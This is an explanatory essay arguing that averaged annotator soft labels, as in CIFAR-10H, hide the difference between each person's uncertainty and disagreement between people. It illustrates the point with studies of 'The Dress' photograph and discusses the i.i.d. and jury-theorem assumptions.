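# Why averaging annotators' labels misrepresents how certain each person is

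## What does an averaged label measure?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, or messages by whether they are sarcastic. Most classifiers learn from examples that people, called annotators, have already labelled. The items and their labels make up a labelled dataset, which developers use to train a classifier and then to test it.

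An annotator gives an item a hard label by picking one category without attaching a probability. Using one annotator per item is cheap, but the dataset then reflects that person's mistakes and habits, so larger projects ask several people. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes two common arrangements. In one, two or three experts label each item, and an adjudication step then settles on a single "gold" label. In the other, a crowd of mostly non-experts does the work faster and for much less money. Annotators disagree under both arrangements, even on tasks that sound mechanical. For example, people tagging parts of speech disagree about whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and experts disagree about such cases much as amateurs do.

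The usual way to turn several answers into one dataset entry is majority vote, which gives the item the category that most of its annotators chose. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but objects to it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. The main alternative is a soft label, which records a probability for each category instead of a single category. The simplest soft label uses the proportion of annotators who chose each category as its probability.

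### The formula and its entropy

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, set out the arithmetic. If M annotators each choose one category for an item, the averaged label gives category k the probability

p(k) = (number of annotators who chose k) / M

The list of shares is literally an average. If we write each person's answer as a row of zeros with a single 1 under the chosen category, then add up the rows and divide by M, the number of people, we get the share who chose each category.

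Researchers often summarise such a list by its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

The sum runs over all the categories, and a category that nobody chose adds nothing. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. Entropy is 0 when every annotator chose the same category and 1 bit when the votes divide evenly between two. With ten categories, its maximum is about 3.32 bits, when every category gets an equal share of the votes.

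Suppose eight people label a blurry photograph, and five choose "cat", two "dog" and one "deer". Majority vote records "cat". The averaged label records 0.625 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.125 for deer, and its entropy is

0.625 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 ≈ 1.30 bits

where 0.678, 2 and 3 are the values of −log₂ p(k). Had all eight people chosen "cat", majority vote would have produced exactly the same entry, while the entropy of the averaged label would have been 0. So the soft label does preserve something that the vote throws away.

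### CIFAR-10H

Much of the research on averaged labels uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset of human judgements about the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten categories (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the judgements for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 200 images and clicked one of ten labels for each, as quickly and accurately as possible. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious image as an attention check. After the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks, 2,557 people and 511,400 judgements remained, about 51 per image. Participants could not choose two labels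 or indicate how sure they were.

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, analysed the same judgements and found high consensus for most images, which leaves little disagreement to average. The most common confusions were between cats and dogs, deer and horses, and automobiles and trucks. Most of the disagreement is in roughly 30% of the images, according to Peterson and colleagues. Uma and colleagues found that a majority vote over each image's 51 or so clicks reproduces the original CIFAR-10 label for 99.21% of images.

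Although the consensus label is nearly always right, Peterson and colleagues argue for keeping the share of annotators who chose each category, because a classifier should do well on images it has not yet seen. That means keeping its expected loss (its average penalty for poor predictions) low on future images. Expected loss weights the penalty for each possible category y by p(y|x), the probability of category y given the image x. Training on a single consensus label assumes that p(y|x) is zero for every other category, which seems false for images that people confuse. Nobody can observe p(y|x) directly, so the researchers turn to human labels. If the distribution of these labels reflects the natural distribution of categories better than a single label does, it is the better estimate of p(y|x), and a classifier should train on it.

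Uma and colleagues point out that even the least clear CIFAR-10 image shows one real object, so when annotators split between "cat" and "deer", they cannot all be right. p(y|x) could therefore mean either how often images that look like this one turn out to be cats, or how often people who look at this one answer "cat". Annotators' labels measure the second. They are evidence about the first only to the extent that people's guesses match the true frequencies.

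The shares worked as training labels. In 2019 Peterson and colleagues trained eight designs of convolutional neural network, the standard image classifiers of the time, once on ordinary hard labels and once on the human shares. They tested the networks on other images from CIFAR-10 and on sets that were progressively less like the training images. The least similar set included zebras labeled as horses and gazelles labeled as deer. They measured accuracy and cross-entropy, a loss that grows as a network puts less probability on the correct label.

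| Test images | Measure | Hard labels | Human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Remotest set | Accuracy | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Remotest set | Cross-entropy | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Networks trained on the shares were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. They also did better on images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool them. After one such attack, their cross-entropy was roughly half that of the hard-label networks, though accuracy improved in only five of the eight designs.

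Later work has weakened the accuracy part of this finding. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) argue that collecting many new judgements also corrects wrong labels, so a gain may come from the corrections rather than from using soft labels. They had 480 people relabel images of digits and compared soft labels with majority votes over the same new judgements. Soft labels still produced some gain in accuracy. Their larger benefit, especially on difficult images, was in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur.

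The objection has limited force for CIFAR-10H, since majority vote changes fewer than 1% of the labels. Even so, the gain in accuracy is small. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained networks on soft labels and on majority votes from the same CIFAR-10H clicks. Accuracy was 86.9% with soft labels and 85.7% with majority votes, a gap about as wide as the variation between training runs. The loss measured against the human shares was 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority votes, a gap several times wider than that variation. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) used 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to include many on which people disagree. Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy (78.1% against 78.5%), but they cut the average divergence between the predictions and the human shares from 0.596 to 0.406.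 The most dependable result is therefore that a network trained on the shares gets better at predicting them. How useful that is depends on what we can infer from the shares about the people who clicked.

### Three groups with one average

In a hypothetical example based on "The Dress", a 2015 photograph that divided its viewers, three large groups of people must label a photographed garment "blue" or "white". Each person has an individual distribution, meaning the probabilities with which they would give each label. In group A, everyone is torn and would say "blue" with probability 0.5. In group B, half the members are certain the garment is blue and the other half are certain it is white. In group C, half the members would say "blue" with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1.

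| Group | Chance of "blue", first half of the group | Chance of "blue", second half | Average | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The last two columns are the same for every group. They describe the population average, which is the mean of the individual distributions and is what the shares in a dataset such as CIFAR-10H estimate. The groups differ in within-person uncertainty, which is how unsure a single person is about the item, and in between-person disagreement, which is how far different people's distributions lie from one another. Within-person uncertainty is as high as it can be in group A and absent in group B, while between-person disagreement is higher in B than in A. An entropy of 1 bit could come entirely from uncertainty, entirely from disagreement, or from a mixture, as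 in group C. A later section separates the two algebraically.

The average is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group, asked once, will reply "blue". It is one half in all three groups, and it is correct for each. Anyone who only wants to predict the next person's reply needs nothing more. Training on soft labels has the same target. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that it has the same expected objective as drawing one label at random from the annotators' distribution at the start of each pass through the data and training on it as an ordinary hard label.

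An averaged label doesn't show how sure any one person is. Suppose the questioner asks the same person again after they have forgotten their first reply. The second reply matches the first every time in group B, half the time in group A, and about four times in five in group C (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). These rates can't be recovered from the 50/50 average, and more annotators would only make that average more precise. If each person clicked once, publishing every click for a single image wouldn't help either, because a "blue" from someone who is torn looks the same as a "blue" from someone who is certain.

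People also may not click in proportion to their doubts. The table assumes that someone at 90/10 would say "white" one time in ten. Someone who always clicks the likelier label would never say it, and if everyone in group C did this, the group's clicks would match group B's. Collins and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every annotator is 51% sure that an image belongs to one category and 49% sure that it belongs to another. All of them may click the first, and the averaged label then shows perfect agreement and an entropy of 0, although each annotator is almost undecided. So low entropy doesn't prove that annotators are confident either. Annotators could state their probabilities instead of clicking, and some datasets now collect these, but averaging them would again make groups A, B and C look the same.

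Researchers have often read the entropy of the shares as a measure of doubt anyway. Battleday and colleagues correctly describe the CIFAR-10H shares as an approximation to a "population-level guess distribution", but they also write that people are "far less certain" on the images with divided votes, which would be true of group A and false of group B. Uma and colleagues explicitly take the entropy of an item's labels to show how much the item confused the people who labelled it. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset for detecting sarcasm, averages three yes-or-no labels per item. A two-to-one split has an entropy of about 0.92 bits, and the accompanying paper treats the 16.1% of items with a split as cases of genuine uncertainty. Singh and colleagues write that models trained on such distributions are "uncertain precisely where humans are".

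In CIFAR-10H, averaged labels plausibly reflect how unsure each person was, because the images are only 32 by 32 pixels and a person looking at a blurry one probably does feel unsure. This inference depends on knowing what the images look like, and it applies poorly to sarcasm or toxicity, where two readers can each be confident and still disagree.

Plank lists annotator uncertainty and genuine disagreement as different sources of variation in labels, and holds that aggregation obscures them. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators and each annotator's confidence (a person's own report of how sure they are) as separate indicators. Collins and colleagues say the CIFAR-10H labels cover ambiguity across people but miss each individual's uncertainty.

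Uma and colleagues describe an older language experiment in which both patterns appeared. Massimo Poesio and Ron Artstein asked 18 students to work through the same stretch of dialogue and decide what expressions such as "it" referred to. Students could select more than one answer if they found an expression ambiguous, and at least one student did so for at least 10% of the 72 expressions. For some other expressions, no student marked any ambiguity, but different students chose different, equally valid answers. A tally of those answers would look like doubt, even though each student had chosen a single reading. Choosing a single reading doesn't show that these students belong in group B, because they may have hesitated over it.

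## Why do viewers of "The Dress" disagree, and how settled is each person's view?

"The Dress" is a phone photograph of a striped lace dress that Cecilia Bleasdale took in an English shop one afternoon in February 2015. The dress is blue and black, but when the photograph appeared on Tumblr later that month, many people saw white and gold. Viewers disagreed even when they were looking at the same screen, according to Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*. An early internet poll drew about three million answers, of which 68% were white and gold and 32% blue and black, according to Jonauskaite, Dael and colleagues (2018), in *Stripping #The Dress*.

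A poll like this yields one pair of percentages, which could come from viewers who are individually unsure or from confident viewers who disagree with each other. Experiments on the photograph help distinguish between these possibilities.

### How an assumed light changes the colour

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the light falling on it and on how much of that light the surface reflects. In any band of wavelengths,

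light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share reflected

The light that reaches the eye depends on both the colour of a surface and the lighting. A white sheet in bluish shade and a pale blue sheet in white light can therefore look the same to the eye. To recover the sheet's colour, the brain has to assume something about the lighting and discount it, which means removing its contribution from what the eye received. The resulting ability to see an object as the same colour under different lights is called colour constancy. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) say in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"* that people discount the lighting automatically and mostly without noticing.

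A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how people can see different colors in the same picture. Suppose the pale stripes send the eye 50 units of reddish light and 70 of bluish light, and the dark stripes send 35 and 20. Dividing each amount by how much light of that color the viewer assumes is falling on the dress gives the share that the fabric seems to reflect.

| Assumed light (reddish, bluish) | Pale stripes seem to reflect | Dark stripes seem to reflect | Colours seen |
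|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and dim (60, 84) | 83% and 83% | 58% and 24% | White and gold |
| Warm and bright (140, 80) | 36% and 88% | 25% and 25% | Blue and black |
| Neutral (100, 100) | 50% and 70% | 35% and 20% | Blue and brown |

A fabric that reflects both bands equally has no tint, so it looks white, grey or black depending on how much it reflects. Someone who assumes the dress is in cool light, such as shade under a blue sky, attributes the blue to the light and sees a white dress with gold stripes. Someone who assumes warm light, such as light from an old-fashioned bulb, attributes the yellow to the light and sees blue and black.

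Most photographs contain enough clues to the lighting for everyone to reach about the same answer. But in this one, Witzel and colleagues explain, the colours of both kinds of stripe vary along a single line from blue to yellow, and the average colour of the background lies close to that line. The contrast between dress and background could therefore come from the fabric or from different lighting in the two places. The line is also close to the range of daylight colours, where people are especially uncertain in judging colour. Wallisch adds that the top of the picture suggests daylight and the bottom suggests artificial light.

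Changing these properties weakens the effect. When Karl Gegenfurtner and others rotated the picture's colours away from the blue-yellow line, all observers reported similar colours, according to Witzel and colleagues. The layout matters too. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested 24 people who saw white and gold and 24 who saw blue and black, and found that scrambling the image narrowed the gap between the two groups.

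### Three peaks in the colour matches

The early polls made people choose between two pairs of colours, so the answer options might have created the split. To test this, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015, *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*) asked 1,401 people, most of them recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to fill in the two colours they saw. Of these, 57% described a blue and black dress, 30% white and gold, 11% blue and brown, and 2% something else. The 313 people who had never seen the picture before split in much the same way as the rest. Differences also appeared among 53 people who used one calibrated display in a windowless room, so varying screens can't be the whole explanation either.

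These percentages still depend on how the researchers sorted people's words. They counted "white, brown" as white and gold, "blue, gray" as blue and black, and "blue, gold" as blue and brown. To get a measure that didn't rely on words, they also asked participants to adjust a colour picker until it matched four marked places on the dress. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the average matches of white/gold viewers were 13 to 21 points lighter than those of blue/black viewers. The researchers plotted each person's match for a pale stripe against their match for a dark one, and the plot had three peaks, corresponding to the three main verbal descriptions.

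The mean of such matches describes few of the people who made them. It would be something like light blue for the pale stripes and dull brown for the dark ones. That is probably closest to what the 11% in the blue/brown group saw, but 87% of participants described one of the other two combinations. Perception research is prone to this problem because most of its results come from data averaged across observers, according to a piece from American University. Individual differences then appear only as error bars.

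Gegenfurtner, Marina Bloj and Matteo Toscani instead found a continuous range of matches from light blue to dark blue, with no separate peaks, according to the University of Bradford's *Experts from Bradford and Giessen add some colour to the dress debate*. Their observers consistently said "white" when their match was above a certain brightness and "blue" when it was below. Bosco Tjan's students also made matches at many points along a continuum but gave two main answers when they had to name the colours, as Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes.

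If the continuum is the better description, an average match represents people in the middle reasonably well, and vocabulary makes the split look somewhat sharper than it is. Two people who see almost the same pale blue can call it different things, one "white" and the other "blue". Wallisch, who used fixed answer options, concedes that a forced choice arguably turns any continuous distribution into one with two peaks. A hard label has the same effect on any quality that comes in degrees.

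Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because people who name different colours also match different colours. Jonauskaite and colleagues showed this by having 52 students match the colours of small patches cut from the photograph, then vertical strips, then the whole picture. On the isolated patches, students who would later see the dress as white/gold chose colours as light as those chosen by students who would see it as blue/black. On the strips and the whole picture, the white/gold viewers chose lighter colours. The disagreement appeared once people could see the pattern of the dress, even with little of the surrounding scene.

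Lafer-Sousa and colleagues also shifted the answers by changing the display. In their main experiment, they shrank the picture to 36% of its original size to fit on a screen. In a follow-up, they showed it at sizes from 10% to 150%, and white/gold answers became more common as it grew. Their estimate implies that the odds of answering white/gold instead of blue/black are about 1.6 times as high at 150% as at 36%. Blurring the picture shifted answers towards blue and black. The researchers suspect that fine detail, which reveals the material, makes white/gold answers more likely.

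Viewers' reports shifted most when the scene made the lighting clear. The researchers cut out the dress and pasted it, with its pixels unchanged, onto a model shown in either cool shade or warm direct light. In the cool scene, 80% of those who had originally seen blue and black saw white and gold. In the warm scene, 64% of those who had originally seen white and gold saw blue and black. Most viewers can evidently see either combination when the light is clear, so their disagreement over the original is mostly about how the dress is lit.

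### Who sees white and gold?

People's judgements of the lighting support this account. Witzel and colleagues had 31 people match both the colours of the dress and the colour of the light they thought was falling on it. Those who assumed a bluer light tended to match the dress to a less blue colour. Wallisch surveyed 13,417 people online in two runs, beginning in March 2015 and March 2016. People who believed the dress was in shadow were more likely to see it as white and gold, and the share of white/gold answers varied with this belief by about 20 percentage points in the first run and 40 in the second.

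This correlation could arise because people infer the lighting from the colours they see. A person who sees white fabric with a blue tint, for example, might conclude afterwards that it was in shadow. The pasted scenes are evidence against this explanation, as is a second experiment by Witzel and colleagues. They suggested one lighting or the other to people before showing them the photograph, and this influenced the colours people reported.

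It is much less clear why people make different assumptions about the light. Wallisch proposes that early risers ("larks") have seen more bluish daylight over their lives and late risers ("owls") more yellowish lamplight, so each group discounts the light it knows best. In both runs, the share of people who saw white and gold rose at each step from self-described strong owls to strong larks. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant trend in this direction. *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* found no significant association among 52 people, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

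Witzel and colleagues doubt that a general expectation about light is needed. They think people may come up with an assumption on the spot to make sense of this particular scene. An experiment described by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and colleagues (2020) in *How stable is perception in #TheDress and #TheShoe?* fits this view well. The researchers covered the background and much of the dress when people first saw the picture. Most people saw white and gold with black covers, and blue and black with white covers. The majority kept seeing their first colours after the covers came off. Lifelong exposure to daylight or lamplight can't explain why the colour of the cover mattered.

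Differences in the eye may contribute. Rabin, Houser and colleagues (2016), in *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, measured the density of macular pigment, a yellowish pigment in the retina, in 39 people. White/gold viewers tended to have more of it, but Wallisch considers the effect too modest to explain such different experiences. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* lists pupil size as another reported factor. In a twin study that Wallisch cites, genetic factors accounted for about a third of the variation. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that women and older people were somewhat more likely to see white and gold, whereas Wallisch found the effect of sex small and unreliable. In a class of 240 students, Jonauskaite and colleagues could not predict who saw which colours from age, sex, eye colour, recent sleep or caffeine.

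Even the majority answer changes from sample to sample. Two smaller samples leaned heavily towards blue and black. *Individual Differences in Colour Perception* reports one, and Chen and Sakurai (2017) collected the other online and reported it in an abstract for *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision*.

| Sample | People | White/gold | Blue/black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early internet poll | about 3 million | 68% | 32% |
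| Wallisch, first run | 8,084 | 59% | 27% |
| Wallisch, second run | 5,333 | 56% | 31% |
| *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* | 52 | 40% | 29% |
| Jonauskaite and colleagues, classroom | 240 | 38% | 48% |
| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 1,401 | 30% | 57% |
| Chen and Sakurai | 268 | 21% | 79% |
| *Individual Differences in Colour Perception* | 90 | 20% | 71% |

Some of this variation probably comes from the researchers' methods. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues used a small picture, which favours blue and black. Wallisch asked people to remember what they first saw, and most of those whose view had since changed had moved from white and gold towards the true colours. The studies also differ in who took part and which answers they could choose. A population average for this photograph therefore applies only to the population and display used to measure it, and treating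 57% or 30% as a property of the image will lead to wrong predictions about the next sample.

### The shoe and the crocs

People also disagree about "the shoe", a photograph of a trainer that some see as pink with white laces and others as grey with turquoise laces. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues tested 42 people, and 26% saw pink and white. As with The Dress, people's first view of the picture mattered. Among people new to the picture who first saw a narrow strip of it between green panels, 72% reported pink and white. Red, blue and yellow panels had no significant effect, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

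Those two pictures divided viewers by accident, but Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, set out to design one that would do so. They reasoned that if assumptions cause the disagreement, it should be possible to produce it on purpose. They photographed pink or mint-green crocs (rubber clogs) against a plain black background and adjusted coloured light until the crocs reflected something close to grey. White tube socks in the same picture took on the colour of the light. Viewers who assumed that the socks were white could use them to work out the lighting and recover the colour of the crocs, while viewers who took the tint to be the socks' real colour would see grey or green crocs.

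The design worked when tested on 5,762 online participants. Under ordinary light, about 98% agreed on the colour of the crocs. Under the altered light, they agreed far less. In the most divisive picture, which showed pink crocs, four different answers were each given by more than 10% of viewers. The most common was green, at 40%. People who saw the socks as white were more than twelve times as likely to see the crocs as pink as people who did not.

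Wallisch and Karlovich tested whether participants were simply guessing under such odd lighting by comparing each person's answers across the five altered pictures, which appeared on separate pages with no way back. People who guess afresh each time should show no pattern from one picture to the next. But those who saw a given colour in the most divisive picture were more likely to see that colour in each of the others, by 21 percentage points on average. For example, 18% of all participants saw pink in another picture of the pink crocs, compared with 86% of those who had seen pink in the divisive one. This is good evidence of stable differences between people, which a single averaged label for any one of the pictures would have hidden.

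The differences between viewers are also specific to the kind of picture. Almost 90% of those who saw pink in the divisive picture of crocs also saw a pink shoe, compared with just over 10% of those who saw green. But how people saw the crocs barely predicted how they would see The Dress. Wallisch and Karlovich suggest that perception of the crocs and the shoe depends on expectations about fabric, while perception of The Dress depends on expectations about light. So sorting annotators into types with one picture doesn't reliably predict how they will see another.

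### How often one person's view changes

Lafer-Sousa and colleagues brought 28 of their laboratory participants back three to five days later, and three (11%) now described different colours, which suggests fairly settled views. But among participants who knew the picture before the study, 45% said its colours had switched for them at some point since they first saw it.

The two figures measure different things. The retest compared two sessions a few days apart, in the same room and on the same screen. The 45% relies on memory and covers any change since a first viewing that may have been weeks earlier, on another device and at another size. The retest was also small, so its result of three out of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 28%. Even a low rate can add up over time. If everyone had an 11% chance of switching in each four-day stretch, about 43% would have switched at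 least once within 20 days.

Longer observation suggests that switches don't accumulate so steadily. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues asked 37 people to look at printed copies of The Dress and the shoe once a day for 14 days, in the same place and light. At a rate of 11% every four days, around 11 people would have switched on The Dress, but only two did. Three switched on the shoe. Both people who switched on The Dress mainly saw white and gold, but saw black and blue for a few seconds during a viewing. This happened to one of them every day. Seven of the 37 remembered at least one switch from before the experiment.

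Many of the changes people remember may therefore have happened in the first days, or have come from switching screens or learning the dress's real colours. Jonauskaite and colleagues surveyed Swiss students in class only four days after the picture appeared online, and about a third of those who knew the picture already saw different colours from the ones they had first seen. Most of these students had first seen white and gold.

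Vision scientists call an image multistable if a viewer can see it in different ways without the image changing, and bistable if there are two ways to see it. The standard example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces can appear to be in front. Most people's view of it flips back and forth while they look. Lafer-Sousa and Conway argued in 2017 that The Dress is also bistable, but switches over minutes to days. According to Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues' summary of that analysis, about half of the observers had experienced at least one switch, and about 12% reported frequent switches. Prior knowledge, exposure to versions with clear lighting, and where people looked all affected the switching.

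Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues accept that some people's switches look like bistability, including those of participants who could make the other colours appear by concentrating. But they found that most people's percept was stable. They suggest that the first viewing creates a strong bias, which a realistic photograph then sustains because people expect real objects to keep their colour. In Wallisch's surveys, only about 1% of people described the colours as switching or ambiguous. Wallisch and Karlovich therefore describe such images as bistable across the population but not within an individual.

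If each person answers once, a Necker cube could divide a crowd as evenly as a picture that looks different to different people but never changes for any one of them, just as groups A and B had the same average. Each viewer of the cube switches between two interpretations, while most viewers of The Dress see only one colour combination and disagree with each other about which it is. A minority see both combinations at different times.

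### Three questions about one dress

Wallisch and Karlovich asked participants, "What is the color of the dress in this image?" A labeller could interpret this question in three ways.

The question "What colour is the dress?" could be about the garment that hung in the shop, the pixels in the photo, or what the viewer sees. The garment's colour has a correct answer, blue and black, which many people know from the news. An instrument can measure the colour of the pixels, which most people call blue and brown when they see them alone against a neutral background. No one knows better than the viewer which colours the viewer sees.

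Most people don't separate the colours they see from the colours they think are correct unless a researcher makes them. Karlsson and Allwood (2016), in *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress' Colors?*, showed the photograph to 186 people and asked which colours they perceived and then, on a new page, what the correct answer was. Among the 150 who already knew the picture, 66 saw white and gold, and 28 of those 66 said that the correct answer was blue and black. The 33 newcomers all either named the colours they saw or said that there was no correct answer, an option that 41% of all participants chose.

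A person in that group of 28 would answer "white" to one version of the question and "blue" to another, and could be entirely sure both times. If a dataset's instructions don't specify which version to answer, some of the disagreement in its labels will come from people answering different questions.

This may have happened even in careful experiments. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked people to fill in the colours they saw, but their later instructions for using the colour picker mentioned "the color of the pixels you see in the image". They also suggest that people who reported blue and brown may have judged the pixels piece by piece, though these people might equally have assumed a neutral light. If the first explanation is right, part of the third peak comes from people approaching the task differently.

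### Whether viewers feel sure

Stable answers don't prove that people are confident. Someone might say "blue" every day for two weeks and have some doubt each time. Someone watching a Necker cube may be sure at any given moment which face is in front, even though their answer keeps changing.

Descriptions of The Dress often don't separate how the colours look to people from how sure people are about them. Witzel and colleagues write that observers are "firmly convinced" about the colours, but their evidence is that few people can switch from one colour combination to the other and that the photograph looks real. Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw "The Dress" Differently* (2017) describes a brain that "confidently fills in the gaps" by making assumptions, but this is an automatic process and tells us little about how sure a person would say they were.

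A confidence rating from each viewer would measure certainty directly, but the surveys by Lafer-Sousa, Wallisch, Jonauskaite, Karlsson and their co-authors include none for the colours people saw. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues told unsure participants to "take your best guess", so the data don't show who hesitated. Real viewers are therefore only partly like group B in the earlier example, whose members disagree and are each certain. There is good evidence that real viewers disagree and mostly keep to their answers, but any claim that they are certain is a guess.

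Many participants in Wallisch's surveys were unsure about the lighting. In the first run, a third were not sure whether the dress was in shadow, and in the second, nearly two-fifths were not sure whether the light was natural or artificial. Nearly all of these unsure participants still reported definite colours, although the survey had no "not sure" option for colour. People seem able to see a clear colour without knowing what light they have assumed, which fits the idea that the brain discounts the light automatically.

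Wallisch and Karlovich came closest to asking about confidence when they asked participants whether some of their beliefs might be wrong. Participants who did not accept this were less likely to see the crocs in the colour they have under ordinary light. The answers were unrelated to how participants saw The Dress. The question was about beliefs in general, and Wallisch and Karlovich later wrote that they should have asked about something closer to perception.

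## What does the i.i.d. assumption say about labels, and when does it fail?

Observations are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each one is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. Two labels for an item are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. They are identically distributed if both have the same probability of being "blue", the same probability of being "white", and so on for every category. Repeated rolls of one die meet both conditions. If you roll a die once and write the result on ten cards, the cards are identically distributed, since each is equally likely to show a six, but they aren't independent, so it would be a mistake to count them as ten rolls.

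*Subjective Logic Encodings* notes that researchers commonly assume an item's crowd labels are samples from one distribution over the categories. Gala's (2026) lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, give a typical version. They treat several annotators' labels for an image as samples from P(Y|X = x), the probability of label Y given image x, and add that more labels are better. The entropy of each category's share of the labels can then measure how uncertain the image is. Part of this view is right even for a picture like The Dress, but part of it is wrong.

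### What independence buys

The classic argument for asking several people relies on independence. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first jury theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence determine how well the group does. In the usual version, every voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters n,

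P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 11 about 92% of the time. With enough voters, the figure gets as close to 100% as anyone likes.

Majority voting helps much less when annotators share errors. Suppose annotators are still right 70% of the time, but some images mislead nearly everyone. Each annotator is right with probability 0.85 on 80% of images and with probability 0.1 on the other 20%. A majority of 11 is now right about 80% of the time instead of 92%, and adding annotators can't raise it above 80%, because most of them get the misleading images wrong. The annotators still answer independently on any given image, but their answers are dependent across images,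 because one annotator's mistake suggests that the image is misleading and the next annotator will probably make the same mistake.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than one of its members. For example, three annotators might all be right on 55% of items, while exactly one of them is right on each of the other items, with each annotator being that one equally often. Each person is then right 70% of the time (0.55 + 0.45/3), but the majority is right only 55% of the time.

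The theorem also implies that when p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. In the early internet poll on The Dress, 32% of people answered blue and black, the garment's actual colours. If we treat those answers as votes about the garment, the majority vote of 11 such people would be right about 10% of the time, and that of three million almost never.

The theorems also require one alternative to be objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind them in a book chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*. The garment's colour meets that condition, but what viewers see in the photograph doesn't, because two viewers can give different answers and both be right. In that case, a bigger sample only gives a better estimate of how many people see each colour combination.

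### One true claim and one false one

People often confuse two claims about an item's labels. The weaker claim, that the labels are i.i.d. draws from the population average, is true whenever a project picks people at random from a large population and each labels the item once. It is true even in group B, where half the members are certain the garment is blue and half are certain it is white.

To see why, write pᵢ for the probability that person i says "blue". If the population has N members and the project picks one at random, the chance of a "blue" is

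(1/N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) = p̄

which is the population average. The project picks the second person without regard to the first, so the chance of a second "blue" is p̄ again, whatever the first person said. Nobody in group B ever wavers, but the questioner doesn't know in advance who will turn up, and that alone makes the answers behave like tosses of a fair coin.

The stronger claim is that every annotator has the same individual distribution, so p̄ describes both the crowd and each person in it. This is true in group A, where everyone is torn, but false in group B and in group C, whose members lean 90/10 one way or the other. Collecting more i.i.d. labels can't support the claim, because the labels are i.i.d. whether or not it is true.

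*Subjective Logic Encodings* objects to the common assumption because each label passes through one annotator's opinion, and annotators differ in confidence and reliability. This is a good objection to the stronger claim, but it doesn't refute the weaker one. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) are more precise in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. They call the idea of a single human distribution a simplification, since a population can contain subpopulations that the overall distribution doesn't represent.

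*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) models labellers who answer independently, each with their own distribution over the labels, so the labels are independent but not identically distributed. This is consistent with the argument above because the two descriptions condition on different information. The labels have different distributions if we know that the first came from Ann and the second from Bob, but the same distribution if we know only that two random people answered.

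Gala's slides describe the uncertainty that remains in the labels as a property of the data, but also say that a project could reduce it by hiring more meticulous annotators. The second remark is more useful, because the entropy of the labels depends on the people as much as on the image. If a project recruited only from the "blue" half of group B, the entropy of its labels would fall from 1 bit to 0 even though the photograph was the same.

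### When labels stop being independent

Even the weaker claim holds only if each label comes from a different, randomly chosen person. In group B, someone who says "blue" once will say it every time, so ten answers from that person give no more information than one. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues guarded against repeat answers in their online survey of The Dress by rejecting 70 people who had enrolled more than once. Gala's slides list both "different people" and "same person at different times" as ways of getting several labels for an image, but the first estimates the population average and the second estimates that person's own distribution.

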